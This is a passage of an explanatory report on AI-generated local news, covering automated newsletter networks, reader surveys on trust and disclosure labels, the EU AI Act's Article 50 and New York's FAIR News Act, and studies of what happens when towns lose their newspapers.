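Good Daily, another newsletter network, was harder to recognize. In early 2025 Nieman Lab reported that one person was using language models to produce newsletters for 355 American towns and cities, each under its own name. The sign-up pages showed testimonials from the same people in dozens of places and questionable statistics, according to a summary in Local News Industry Pulse's *A look inside an AI generated local newsletter network*. The newsletters could still be useful as lists of links to local stories, but a testimonial that appeared to come from a neighbor was probably from someone who had never lived in the town.

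#### Do the links send readers back?

Some of Patch's readers evidently click through to the original stories, because they complain about paywalls. St. John considers these clicks a benefit, since they send people to outlets that need subscribers. He said only two news outlets in the country had opted out.

The numbers are small for any one paper, though. A million subscribers across 14,000 communities is about 70 each. If one in 20 clicked on a story from the local paper, the paper would get three or four visits from each issue. Most communities will be below that average, because a few large ones probably have many of the subscribers. Visits also depend on the software choosing the paper's stories, which it didn't do in Frederick. Readers have little reason to click if the summary tells them that the library is closed on Monday. These newsletters probably won't hurt or help most papers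 much.

### What no recording contains

State laws allow councils to discuss some matters in private, typically lawsuits, personnel and land purchases. When the public session resumes, the recording may contain only a short announcement or a vote with no explanation, and an accurate summary of that part will be just as short. A reporter can ask council members afterward what happened, and one of them may answer.

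Many public decisions also leave little trace in a transcript. In the earlier water meter example, the transcript would include the motion to approve a whole list of items but might never mention the meters. Software that also reads the agenda packet, as Civilio's might, could find the contract and its price, but probably not the losing bids or the winning firm's tie to the mayor.

City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, uses AI to prepare people to attend public meetings. It runs a network in more than 20 cities that pays residents, called Documenters, to take notes. Its software uses earlier notes to draft a short briefing on the agency's background, regular speakers, recent topics and jargon, which editors then correct. For example, a Documenter who has read that a town's second well is closed is more likely to notice a related remark by an engineer. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential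 in AI-Assisted Local News* cites the program as a model and argues that newsrooms that adopt AI should also involve residents. The program costs more than $25 a meeting, but a Documenter can follow the engineer into the hallway and ask about the well.

Even a complete record of a meeting covers only the people who came to speak. Martin and Venugopal matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records and found that about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke at a council meeting in a given year. Speakers were on average four years older than other registered voters and somewhat more likely to own their homes. Sixty-two percent of speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters.

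At a hearing on annual inspections of rental apartments, three landlords might speak against the plan while no tenants attend because many work evenings. An automated summary would correctly report that everyone who spoke was opposed. A reporter could also visit one of the buildings the next day.

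## What readers think of machine-written news

Patch's software-compiled newsletters have nearly a million subscribers, but only about one person in eight tells pollsters they are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. That answer is about AI news in general, so it doesn't show whether the same person would notice that software wrote a particular article, or would stop reading if it were labeled as such.

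### Opinions about AI in the news

The one-in-eight figure comes from *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), published by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and Britain, in August and September 2026. On average, 12% were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, 19% with AI news with some human oversight, and 67% with news made by people.

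Human oversight closed only 7 points of a 55-point gap. That is discouraging for papers that rely on oversight, like the Plain Dealer. But "some oversight" could mean a reporter checking every line against her own notes or a contractor skimming 15 stories a day, and respondents had to guess which. People might be more comfortable if the question described a reporter who gathered the facts and approved the draft.

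Readers' comfort with AI also depends on the kind of article. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that survey respondents were especially uncomfortable with AI in commentary and opinion. The article was itself drafted by a language model and edited by Abu-Fadel, according to a notice at the bottom.

American polls have found similar views. In a Pew survey described in Digital Content Next's *Americans skeptical about AI's role in journalism* (2025), 41% of Americans thought AI would write a news story worse than a professional journalist, 19% thought it would do better and 20% thought it would do about as well. Two-thirds were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

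This question compares AI with a professional journalist, which is the right comparison in Cleveland. In a county without a newspaper, the alternative to a machine-written report on the school board is usually no report. Someone there could think AI would do a worse job than a journalist and still want the newsletter.

Pew Research Center (2025) also asked 5,023 people how important it was to them to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made pictures, videos and text. It was extremely important to 46% and very important to another 30%. Only 12% were confident that they could tell, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. That headline goes a little beyond Pew's question, which didn't mention labels. Because the question also covered pictures and videos, some people may have been thinking of fake videos of politicians rather than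 a report on a zoning hearing.

Surveys that do ask about disclosure in news find even stronger support. Trusting News, a group that advises newsrooms on how to earn trust, found in 2024 that 94% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose AI use, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). A later survey, described in Local Media Association's *New research shows survey respondents want human involvement, guardrails, transparency* (2025), let respondents choose among attitudes, including "cautious but open-minded". Walsh, who presented the results, thought local outlets might be able to win over people who chose that answer, but warned that a newsroom could run into trouble if it embraced AI when its audience dislikes it.

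### Can readers recognize machine-written text?

Most people's lack of confidence in their ability to spot machine-written news appears to be justified. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports a study in which 1,054 people rated whether news texts seemed to be written by a person or a machine. The average ratings for human and machine text were almost the same, differing by only 4% of the ratings' typical spread (Cohen's d = 0.04). With a difference that small, someone using the ratings to pick out the machine text from a random pair, one human and one machine, would be right at best about 51% of the time.

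The study reports 2,318 judgments, but it also reports that every participant judged at least five texts, which would total more than 5,000. Either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong. The main result is still plausible because other studies have found similar results.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on many kinds of content, includes several tests in which people did little better than guessing at whether something was made by AI or a human. In one, 63 university lecturers, who have more reason than most newspaper readers to practice spotting AI writing, correctly identified 57% of the AI-written academic passages and 64% of the human-written ones.

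The exception is people who often use a language model to write. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) gave five of them sets of 60 articles, half by people and half by models, with the same headlines in both halves. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They presumably recognized phrasing they had seen in hundreds of drafts. But the models wrote their half from start to finish, and a draft that a reporter had revised would probably be harder to spot.

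People can get better at recognizing AI-generated text if they receive feedback. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed participants pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model, and gave half of them feedback on their guesses. Both groups found the AI text more readable about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was human, which led them to the wrong answer. Participants who received feedback made this mistake less often.

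Readers may find a volunteer's slightly clumsy account of a planning meeting less human than a smooth article on a site with no staff, which could be bad for small papers. Newspaper readers also don't normally learn whether they guessed right, because nobody tells them afterward who wrote the story.

Residents have one advantage over the participants in these experiments because they know the place. Patch's readers write in when it sends them news about the wrong Springfield. But they are recognizing a mistake rather than a style, so local knowledge helps only when an article contains an error that a resident would know about. When a rewrite is accurate, like most of those on the South Florida Standard, readers depend on the publisher to tell them that a machine wrote it.

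### What a label does to trust

Ten newsrooms working with Trusting News added AI disclosures to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. A journalist had reviewed every story, and most of the labels said so, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. The survey asked whether the information in the label made readers more or less likely to trust the story they had just read. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* reports that 42% said less likely and 30% more likely.

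The test's main strength is that it used real readers of real articles. But the newsrooms had no comparison group that saw the same stories without a label, so the test can't measure how much trust changed. Readers also chose whether to answer, and those annoyed by the label may have been more likely to respond. Still, for 30% of respondents, hearing about the AI and the journalist who checked it was a point in the story's favor.

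In the experiment reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line label or a detailed one. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure trust in the article and the outlet, and recorded whether people checked the sources and whether they subscribed. The detailed label lowered both trust and subscriptions. The one-line label gave about the same results as no label.

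With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the short label, so a newsroom can't conclude that a one-line label has no effect. The result for the detailed label is more surprising, because that label contained much of what readers say they want. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) describes detailed disclosures as specifying human oversight, who is accountable and how to report an error. Naming the human reviewer did not prevent the detailed label's negative effect. The paper draws on an experiment with 34 readers, which may well be the same study with some participants removed, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

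One possible explanation is that a long notice makes a small matter seem serious. If a label mentions an editor's review, a correction policy and an address for reporting errors, readers may wonder how many errors there are. Prajod notes that a one-line label can instead set readers searching the article for signs of AI, because they learn that AI was involved but not what it did.

Listing an article's sources seems to preserve readers' trust better than describing how it was reviewed. Toff and Simon (2023) ran an early survey experiment in the United States with real AI-generated articles. People trusted the articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, but did not rate them as less accurate or fair. Including a list of the sources used to generate the article removed most of this loss of trust.

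A source list also has a practical advantage over a label because readers can check it. If the list gives the council's minutes and a time in the recording, a reader can look up the vote, whereas nobody outside the newsroom can check a label's claim that an editor reviewed the article. Source lists are also awkward for publishers that copy. If Nota had listed its sources honestly, many of its articles would have had to name the *Henrico Citizen* or another local paper.

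None of these studies tested local news alone, and readers may care more about a mistake in their own school district. Their findings broadly agree with earlier work, though. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) describe the effects of AI disclosures in previous research as mostly negative. They note that there is little evidence in this research on how labels for different uses of AI compare, so they ran an experiment with 683 people. The comparison matters to a newsroom deciding whether to label an AI-transcribed interview the same way as an AI-written article.

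#### Is lower trust a mistake?

Nearly all readers say they want AI-generated news to be labeled, and many then trust the labeled stories less. These reactions are consistent, because readers can want a label to help them decide how much to trust a story.

The lower trust may also be reasonable. Russell and colleagues found false claims far more often in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones, so it makes sense for readers to become more skeptical when they see an AI label. Labels are meant to help people decide how much to believe, which sometimes means believing an article less.

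Readers see much the same AI notice whether a Lorain County reporter checked the draft against her own notes or nobody opened it. They judge both kinds of article by the average reputation of AI news, so the careful paper loses more trust than its work deserves.

### Does honesty cost more than silence?

Readers can't tell from the prose that software wrote an article. If two papers use the same software to write up the same police log and only one labels its article as machine-written, only that paper loses trust. This gives editors a good reason to drop the label, and the audit of American papers found that almost none used one.

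Not disclosing AI use is risky, however, because readers may find out later. To take invented numbers, a paper with 5,000 subscribers might lose 100 of them by labeling its AI articles, but 1,000 if somebody exposed years of undisclosed use. On average, it would lose fewer subscribers by not labeling the articles unless the chance of exposure was greater than one in ten, so editors may take the risk. Until recently, the chance was probably far below that for a small weekly, but it has risen now that anybody can run a newspaper's whole archive through a detector.

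Most evidence about what happens to news outlets caught using AI without disclosing it comes from scandals. Nota's sites closed within days, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* had to apologize for its list of invented books. But the outrage was over plagiarism and fabrication, which are worse than a missing label, and neither case shows how many readers canceled. A paper caught using AI for accurate weather reports would presumably face much less anger.

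Readers may also get used to labels and stop minding them. In the Trusting News test, people who used AI more in their daily lives responded more positively to the disclosures, while younger people and those who already distrusted the news were more likely to respond negatively. If using AI makes people more accepting of the disclosures, the penalty should shrink as AI spreads.

Readers' discomfort with fully AI-made news has not shrunk so far in surveys, even as more people use AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share of people who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026. Nearly a quarter of respondents had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI. Yet *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that only 12% were comfortable with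 fully AI-made news, the same share as in 2024. AI users are more positive, but this may be because people who were already relaxed about AI started using it first, not because using it changed their minds.

Two years is a short time, and opinion surveys do not test how readers respond to labels. An experiment that showed the same subscribers labeled articles every week for six months would be much better evidence on whether the penalty fades.

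Most local news articles without an AI label really are written by people, so readers have no reason to be suspicious when a label is missing. Economists argue that sellers should eventually disclose what they are selling, because if buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has something to hide, every seller with a decent product has a reason to speak up. This hasn't happened in local news because readers don't make that assumption about unlabeled articles.

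Readers in the experiment that Prajod discusses proposed "no AI" labels, as well as signals for a whole outlet and short labels that open to give more detail. A "no AI" label would reward papers that pay reporters to write, instead of penalizing those that admit to using software. But publishers who invent reporters would also use the label falsely, so someone would need to verify it. The label would also be risky for honest editors, who may unknowingly publish a press release or guest column that a chatbot wrote.

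A law requiring labels on machine-written news would help because papers that obey it could no longer gain an advantage by not disclosing their use of AI. It would do little about sites whose owners nobody can find.

### What people say and what they read

Survey answers about AI-made news poorly predict what people read. In surveys, 12% of respondents say they are comfortable with fully AI-made news, yet the Plain Dealer's podcast articles, which are made largely by AI, drew millions of page views.

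In the six countries that Simon and colleagues have surveyed since 2024, 9% of people use AI directly for news, three times the share in 2024. Of those users, 72% trust the answers. When asked why they use AI, 64% of people mentioned faster or easier answers, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Much of the audience for an automated newsletter probably has similar priorities. Someone checking whether the library is open on Monday has little reason to think about who wrote the sentence.

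The surveys are still useful for predicting what happens when readers do think about AI. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, subscriptions fell along with trust when the disclosure was detailed. Paying for a newspaper is a more deliberate choice than opening a free email, and many subscribers do it partly to support local reporters. A newspaper funded by subscriptions therefore has more to lose if its readers object to AI than a free site funded by advertising. This is unfortunate because the free sites in the earlier cases had less human checking.

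Page views and subscriptions don't measure approval of machine-written news if readers don't know they are reading it. Some followers of a site like Prism's in Gallup might leave if they noticed the small badge beside the reporter's name, while others might stay because they have no other way to learn about a road closure. The number of followers doesn't show how many people are in each group.

### Does distrust spread to real local papers?

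Local papers still have a good deal of trust to lose. Nearly two-thirds of Americans have at least some trust in local news outlets, more than in major newspapers, national network television or cable news, according to Editor & Publisher's *Local news leads in trust, but Americans remain skeptical of journalists’ motives* (2026). A separate survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites*, found that 56% had at least some trust in information from national news organizations, down 11 points from March 2025.

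This lead exists despite the public's low opinion of journalists. The October poll behind the first figure, also described in Medill Local News Initiative's *Alliance for Trust/Medill Trust Tracker* (2026), found that more Americans think most journalists try to manipulate the news than think most try to report it accurately. 77% of Republicans said most journalists manipulate the news, compared with 24% of Democrats. People evidently make an exception for the local station or the paper whose reporter they have met. This is also why people who want their site to be believed give it a name like the County Courier.

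Nothing in the survey supports blaming AI for the 11-point drop in trust in national news. Trust in national news follows politics closely, and most of the fake sites imitate local outlets, which people still trust more. Many of those sites also had so few visitors that they are unlikely to have changed national opinion.

The danger is more realistic in a single town. Readers can't recognize machine-written text, so someone who learns that a newsroom they trusted was fake can't easily tell which other sites to doubt, and the safest response is to trust all of them a little less. An unfamiliar site run by one real reporter would suffer most, because it has no long-established name and may have no office that residents can visit.

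How people learn that a site is fake also matters. When city officials in Gallup discussed warning residents about Prism, they could have told them either to be careful with local news on Facebook or not to rely on Prism. The first warning would also have cast doubt on the weekly *Gallup Sun*.

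## Laws and contracts that require labels on machine-written news

Because labels tend to lower readers' trust, newspapers have little reason to use them unless a law requires every paper to. The European Union has had such a law since August 2026, and New York's legislature has passed a bill that still needs the governor's signature. Some newsroom unions have also negotiated terms on AI with their employers.

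### What the EU requires

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organization that uses AI to generate or alter text must tell readers so if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty falls on the newspaper or website, not on the company that built the model. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule took effect on August 2, 2026, and articles generated before then need no label. The only grace period, which ran until December 2, applied to the hidden marks that AI companies must add to their systems' output so that software can detect it.

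Most local news about government counts as a matter of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention public administration, law enforcement and public health as such matters, and include purely local ones. One of their examples is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the AI Act.

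A chatbot's news summary for a single user does not count as published, so Article 50(4) does not require a label when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate and gets an answer based on a fake local paper.

A publisher can leave out the label if it meets two conditions. First, a person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it. Under the guidelines, reviewers must know the subject and examine the article's substance, including its facts. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility, and the publisher should make their name and contact details easy for readers to find. The exception no longer applies if software makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article.

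The Commission also published a code of practice in June 2026. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), independent experts wrote the code, which sets out practical steps for complying with Article 50. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Publishers that sign can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't must show compliance another way and may get more questions from the authorities. News outlets need the code less than other organizations do, because the guidelines let them rely on their existing editorial standards.

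### A site with no editor and a paper with a hurried one

Suppose Prism had opened one of its automated sites for County Mayo in Ireland. Every article about the county council would need a label, because nobody edited Prism's articles before they ran. The small "AI" badge beside each invented reporter's name might not be enough, because the guidelines require a label that readers will notice and understand. The label must also be there when readers first see the text, so Facebook posts without a badge would probably break the rule. Article 50(4) would not stop Prism from publishing the same mistakes with proper labels.

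Suppose a weekly paper in Mayo has one editor, who gets 15 AI drafts a day and spends two minutes on each, mostly correcting spelling. Under the guidelines, "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" does not count as review, so this paper would have to label its articles too. The paper would not need the labels if the editor compared each draft with the council's minutes and the recording. The Plain Dealer's reporters check drafts against their own notes, which would probably qualify for the exception if the checks are as careful as the paper's editor says.

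This exception is the most useful part of the law because it gives a publisher who dislikes labels a reason to pay for checking. At 20 minutes a draft, the editor in Mayo would need five hours a day to check them all. The publisher might decide that a label is cheaper, or might skip both and claim that the editor checked everything. An official could not easily tell from the published article whether that was true. Careful editors miss things, so a mistake doesn't prove that nobody checked, although a page of invented quotations would be hard to explain if someone had.

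The rule for pictures is stricter, because a news site has to label a deepfake even if an editor has approved it. An image counts as a deepfake if it resembles real people, places or events and could falsely pass as authentic. Surrey Speak's unlabeled image of an elderly woman fighting off a robber would almost certainly have needed a label in the EU. Prism labeled its illustrations, so it might have complied while still giving readers the wrong idea of what a farmer looked like.

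### What New York's bill would do

New York's FAIR News Act was much broader when Senator Patricia Fahy introduced it in July 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required labels for readers and made employers tell their journalists when and how they used generative AI. A human worker with the power to reject an article had to review any AI-generated material before publication. Employers had to keep AI systems from exposing confidential sources, and could not train AI on journalists' work without their consent and a chance to bargain over payment. The bill also prohibited layoffs or shorter hours resulting from the use of generative AI.

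The final text from the New York State Senate kept only the labeling requirement and dropped the duties on human review and source protection. News content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI must carry a disclosure at the top of the page or, for recordings, a spoken one at the start. Lawmakers also added enforcement by the state attorney general, who could issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop further violations. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

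Both chambers passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads To Hochul For Signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto it, and no decision had been reported by early December. If she signs it that day, it will take effect on March 1, 2027.

A recent veto suggests that Hochul may reject the FAIR News Act. On November 20, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their answers may be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Hochul said the bill might conflict with constitutional protections for speech because it applied to all generative AI systems, even those used for art and fiction. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it covers the press, which the Constitution protects especially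 strongly.

#### The copyright exemption

The bill does not require a label on an article that is eligible for copyright registration. In the United States, a work generated entirely by AI has no copyright because it has no human author. But Calvert (2026) explains in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* that, according to the Copyright Office, using AI as an assistive tool does not remove protection from the work as a whole. The exemption would therefore cover many articles that reporters write with some help from AI, and the bill would mainly affect sites like Prism's.

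Papers like the Plain Dealer are harder to classify. A reporter there supplies the facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and the model writes most of the sentences. An editor who checks every fact in a draft and finds nothing to change has added no writing, and so has a weaker claim to authorship than one who rewrites half the paragraphs without checking anything. New York's exemption could therefore favor rewriting over the checking that the EU's exemption rewards.

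### The case against the New York bill

Publishers, broadcasters and press-freedom groups have asked lawmakers or the governor to stop the bill. Their main legal argument is that it compels speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive.

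Supporters of required labels can cite New York's existing requirement to label AI-generated performers in advertisements, though American courts give advertising less protection than journalism. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that a required label forces a newspaper to take a position on a public controversy, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). His argument seems weak for a site with no reporters, where the label would be true, but it is more persuasive for a paper that believes its reporter wrote a story and has to tell readers that software did.

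The bill doesn't define "substantially" either. Hilke Schellmann, the journalism professor who tested chatbots on meeting transcripts, asked whether polishing grammar would be acceptable but using a model for research would not. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds transcription and translation to the uncertain cases. Transcription shouldn't be a problem, because a reporter who works from a machine transcript still writes the article. Translation is less clear, which matters for the small bilingual outlets that rely on it.

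R Street, which generally favors light regulation, expects small newsrooms to label everything or give up AI, because they can't afford lawyers to decide whether each article needs a label. The penalties make this plausible. If a court treated every article as a separate offense, which the bill doesn't specify, a weekly that published 50 unlabeled articles would owe $246,000. If cautious papers labeled everything, readers could no longer use the label to tell machine-written articles from human ones.

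The attorney general's power to investigate may be the most serious problem. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects that the attorney general could examine how reporters gathered a story. To find out how much of an article AI wrote, an investigator might well ask for notes, prompts and drafts. An official who disliked a newspaper's coverage could demand these to punish the paper, even if it had never used AI. New York's shield law should protect confidential sources, but answering a subpoena would still take a small paper time and money.

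The unions that support the bill argue, reasonably, that AI rules shouldn't be left to newsrooms. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main American newspaper union, points out that publishers can change their guidelines whenever they like and nobody can enforce them. In the audit of American papers, even the two that banned AI each had a flagged article. According to the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News to the*, the coalition behind the bill also included the writers' and actors' unions and the Freelancers Union.

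### What a union contract can add

A union contract avoids the constitutional problem because the publisher agrees to its terms. If management breaks them, the union can file a grievance and, under most contracts, take it to an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, the strongest newsroom AI rules of the last two years came from union negotiations. Rottman, who opposes the New York bill, suggests that lawmakers could help by ensuring the state doesn't interfere with this bargaining.

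In the best-known ruling, an arbitrator found in late 2025 that Politico, a national political news organization, had broken its contract with the PEN Guild, its journalists' union. Politico had published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The contract required 60 days' notice before Politico introduced AI that would significantly affect the journalists' work. It also required human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards when the newsroom used AI to gather news.

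The ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, so arbitration did little for the people who had read them. But it showed that a clause on human oversight can be enforceable, unlike a policy on a newspaper's website. Working at the company also gave the journalists an advantage over any outside regulator, because they knew which tools it had introduced and whether anyone had asked them to check the output.

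A local union could use the same approach to bargain over matters that a label law doesn't cover. At a paper like the Plain Dealer, it could ask for a limit on the number of AI drafts a reporter has to check each day, or for a guarantee that the time saved goes to reporting. Management would want something in return, and a union at a paper that is losing money may have to choose between contract terms on AI and pay.

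Many local newsrooms have no union, and the automated networks had hardly anyone who could join one. The South Florida Standard's reporters did not exist, and Nota's chief executive called its editors contractors. American labor law generally gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively.

### Reaching an anonymous site abroad

On paper, both the EU law and the New York bill apply to publishers outside their borders. The EU law covers any organization that foresees people in the EU reading its AI-generated text, which would clearly include a site about County Mayo run from Tel Aviv. The New York bill would cover any news content accessible in the state, so a Kansas newspaper would have to comply if New Yorkers could open its website.

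Finding the publisher is harder. New York's attorney general could subpoena an American hosting company or domain registrar before going to court, which is quicker than the lawsuit a private person would have to file. A subpoena might have identified the owner of the South Florida Standard without the help of a professor and a podcast team. It would be much less useful against someone who had registered the site under a false name through a foreign company. Even if the state knew the publisher's name, it would struggle to collect $1,000 from someone like John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow linked to a network of fake local papers.

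In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The authorities can reduce fines for small companies, which makes the law less of a threat to a struggling weekly. But they also have difficulty enforcing the law against a publisher they can't find, and they can't fine the hosting company or social network in its place. The guidelines don't hold services that only distribute other people's AI-generated text responsible for labeling it, but do encourage these services to preserve labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures for the largest platforms, but this measure doesn't cover written articles.

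Article 50(4) and the New York bill both make the publisher responsible for labeling, so they work best against companies that can be located and have a reputation to lose. These are usually established newspapers, which are also the most likely to correct a mistake when a reader complains. Search engines and hosts can act against a site without finding its owner. Google, for example, could have acted against National Today even if nobody had known who ran it.

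### Labels and accuracy

New York's final bill would make publishers more open about using AI, but it would improve accuracy only where the embarrassment of a label persuaded a publisher to be more careful. A label might make readers more skeptical of an invented quotation, but it wouldn't remove the quotation. Fahy's original bill would have done more because it also required human review, although it didn't say how thorough the review had to be.

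Labels would also not prevent copying. According to the New York bill's findings, AI-generated content plagiarizes other people's work, but the bill would not require the label to identify whose. Nota could have labeled its version of the Henrico bakery story "substantially created by generative artificial intelligence" without naming the reporter who had visited the bakery. A requirement to list sources would have been more useful to her and to readers, who could then have gone to the original.

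The EU's exception and a contract's oversight clause can both reduce errors because someone has to check the draft, but neither requires anyone to look for facts missing from the council's minutes.

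## What happened in places that lost their newspapers

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure the value of local reporters by comparing places that lost a newspaper, or much of its staff, with similar places that kept theirs. Most found modest harm. In the places that lost reporters, local governments pay slightly more to borrow, companies pay more in fines, fewer people run for mayor, and voters stick more closely to one party.

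### How the comparisons work

Looking only at a county before and after its paper closed can give a badly wrong answer. In *Financing dies in darkness*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied the interest rates at which local governments borrow. Rates were falling everywhere. The average rate on new bonds fell from 4.05% to 3.56% in counties that lost a newspaper, and slightly further, from 4.06% to 3.53%, in counties in the same states that had no closure. Without the second group, the figures would suggest that closures lowered borrowing costs.

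Rates fell by 0.491 percentage points in the counties that lost a paper and by 0.536 in the others. The counties that lost a paper therefore paid 0.045 points more than they would have if their rates had fallen as much as the others' did. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as national interest rates, and of any permanent difference between them, such as one county always having been poorer.

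This method's weak point is its assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no paper had closed. A county whose main factory shuts down may lose its newspaper and much of its tax revenue within a year or two, and researchers using the method could then mistakenly attribute the effects of the factory's closure to the newspaper's. They spend much of their effort trying to rule this out.

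### Borrowing costs

Gao and colleagues examined 204 closures between 1996 and 2015 in counties with at most three daily papers. They controlled for each county's population and income and each bond's credit rating. Starting three years after a closure, new bonds cost 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) more. The increase was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a local government repays from a particular project's income, such as a hospital's.

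The average bond issue in the study was about $65 million. Ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on that sum is $65,000 a year, roughly a reporter's salary, or $650,000 over ten years, the figure in the study's abstract. At the average for all bonds, 5.5 basis points, the cost would be about $36,000 a year. A small town that borrows $5 million would pay only $5,000 more a year even at ten basis points, which wouldn't keep a newspaper open.

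Of the 296 papers counted as closures because they dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to publishing fewer than four days a week, and only 68 had closed or been absorbed by another paper. Excluding the papers that had only cut back gave similar results.

To account for local decline, Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost its newspaper with a neighbor of similar population that still had one, since a regional slump should hurt both counties. Rates on revenue bonds rose 7.3 basis points more in the counties that lost their papers. Closures had no significant effect in counties that had started with more than three papers. The researchers also studied closures brought on by Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took advertising from newspapers and reached different areas in different years. Those closures raised rates by four to six basis points.

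Comparing a county with its neighbors can't rule out a shock to that county alone, such as a factory closing. The Craigslist test should, because Craigslist didn't choose which cities to enter based on how well their counties managed money. But Craigslist also took advertising from papers that survived, so some of the effect this test attributes to closures may come from surviving papers getting thinner.

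Lenders might charge more because officials waste more money or because lenders know less about what officials are doing. There is some evidence for both. After a closure, local governments had about four more employees per 1,000 residents, and county deficits rose by about $53 a person. The extra employees aren't proof of waste, since they could have been workers residents wanted, such as nurses. The resale prices of local bonds also varied more, which suggests that buyers were less sure what the bonds were worth.

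A widely reported estimate from June 2026 builds on this study. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, by Matthew Baker and Murphy, one of the original researchers, puts the national cost at $1.1 billion a year. They applied an average of 8.6 basis points from the 2020 results to an estimate of what local governments in news deserts now owe, but didn't test whether the effect still exists.

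The $1.1 billion estimate counts about 2,000 counties as news deserts, compared with Medill's 238, because it uses a trade yearbook that lists mainly larger papers. The 2020 study left out the 1,863 counties that had no daily paper at any time in its data, so the original comparison excluded most of the counties behind the estimate. A county that never had a daily may not pay the same premium as one that lost its daily.

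Baker and Murphy calculate that spending $900 million a year on 15,000 reporters would return 22% if it eliminated the whole extra cost. The 2020 study gives little reason to expect that, because rates fell by only one basis point in 42 counties that gained a newspaper, and that drop could easily be chance. The new papers were small and many of the closed ones had been there for decades, so lenders may take years to respond to new reporting, if they respond at all.

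### Company fines and corruption charges

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied whether companies also behave worse after a local paper closes. They used federal enforcement records from 2000 to 2017, which covered 26,450 violations at 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies. They defined closures more strictly, which left 33 daily papers in 49 counties. In the three years after a closure, violations at local facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

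These percentages are less exact than they look. Most facilities had no violations in most years, so the researchers added one to every total before taking logarithms to keep the zeros in the data. With this many zeros, the result depends partly on the units, so measuring penalties in thousands of dollars would have given a different percentage. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Rebuild Local News describes the 15.2% as a jump in environmental violations, but the figure covers penalties of all kinds, and more than half the violations concerned workplace safety.

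The main weakness of the result is that researchers can count only the violations that regulators catch. The true increase would be larger than measured if a paper's stories used to alert inspectors, because its closure would hide some violations, and smaller if an agency happened to step up inspections in the same places. Still, the effect was concentrated in counties that had a single newspaper and at large or heavily covered companies. This pattern suggests that a local slump did not cause the increase, since a slump would presumably have affected obscure companies too.

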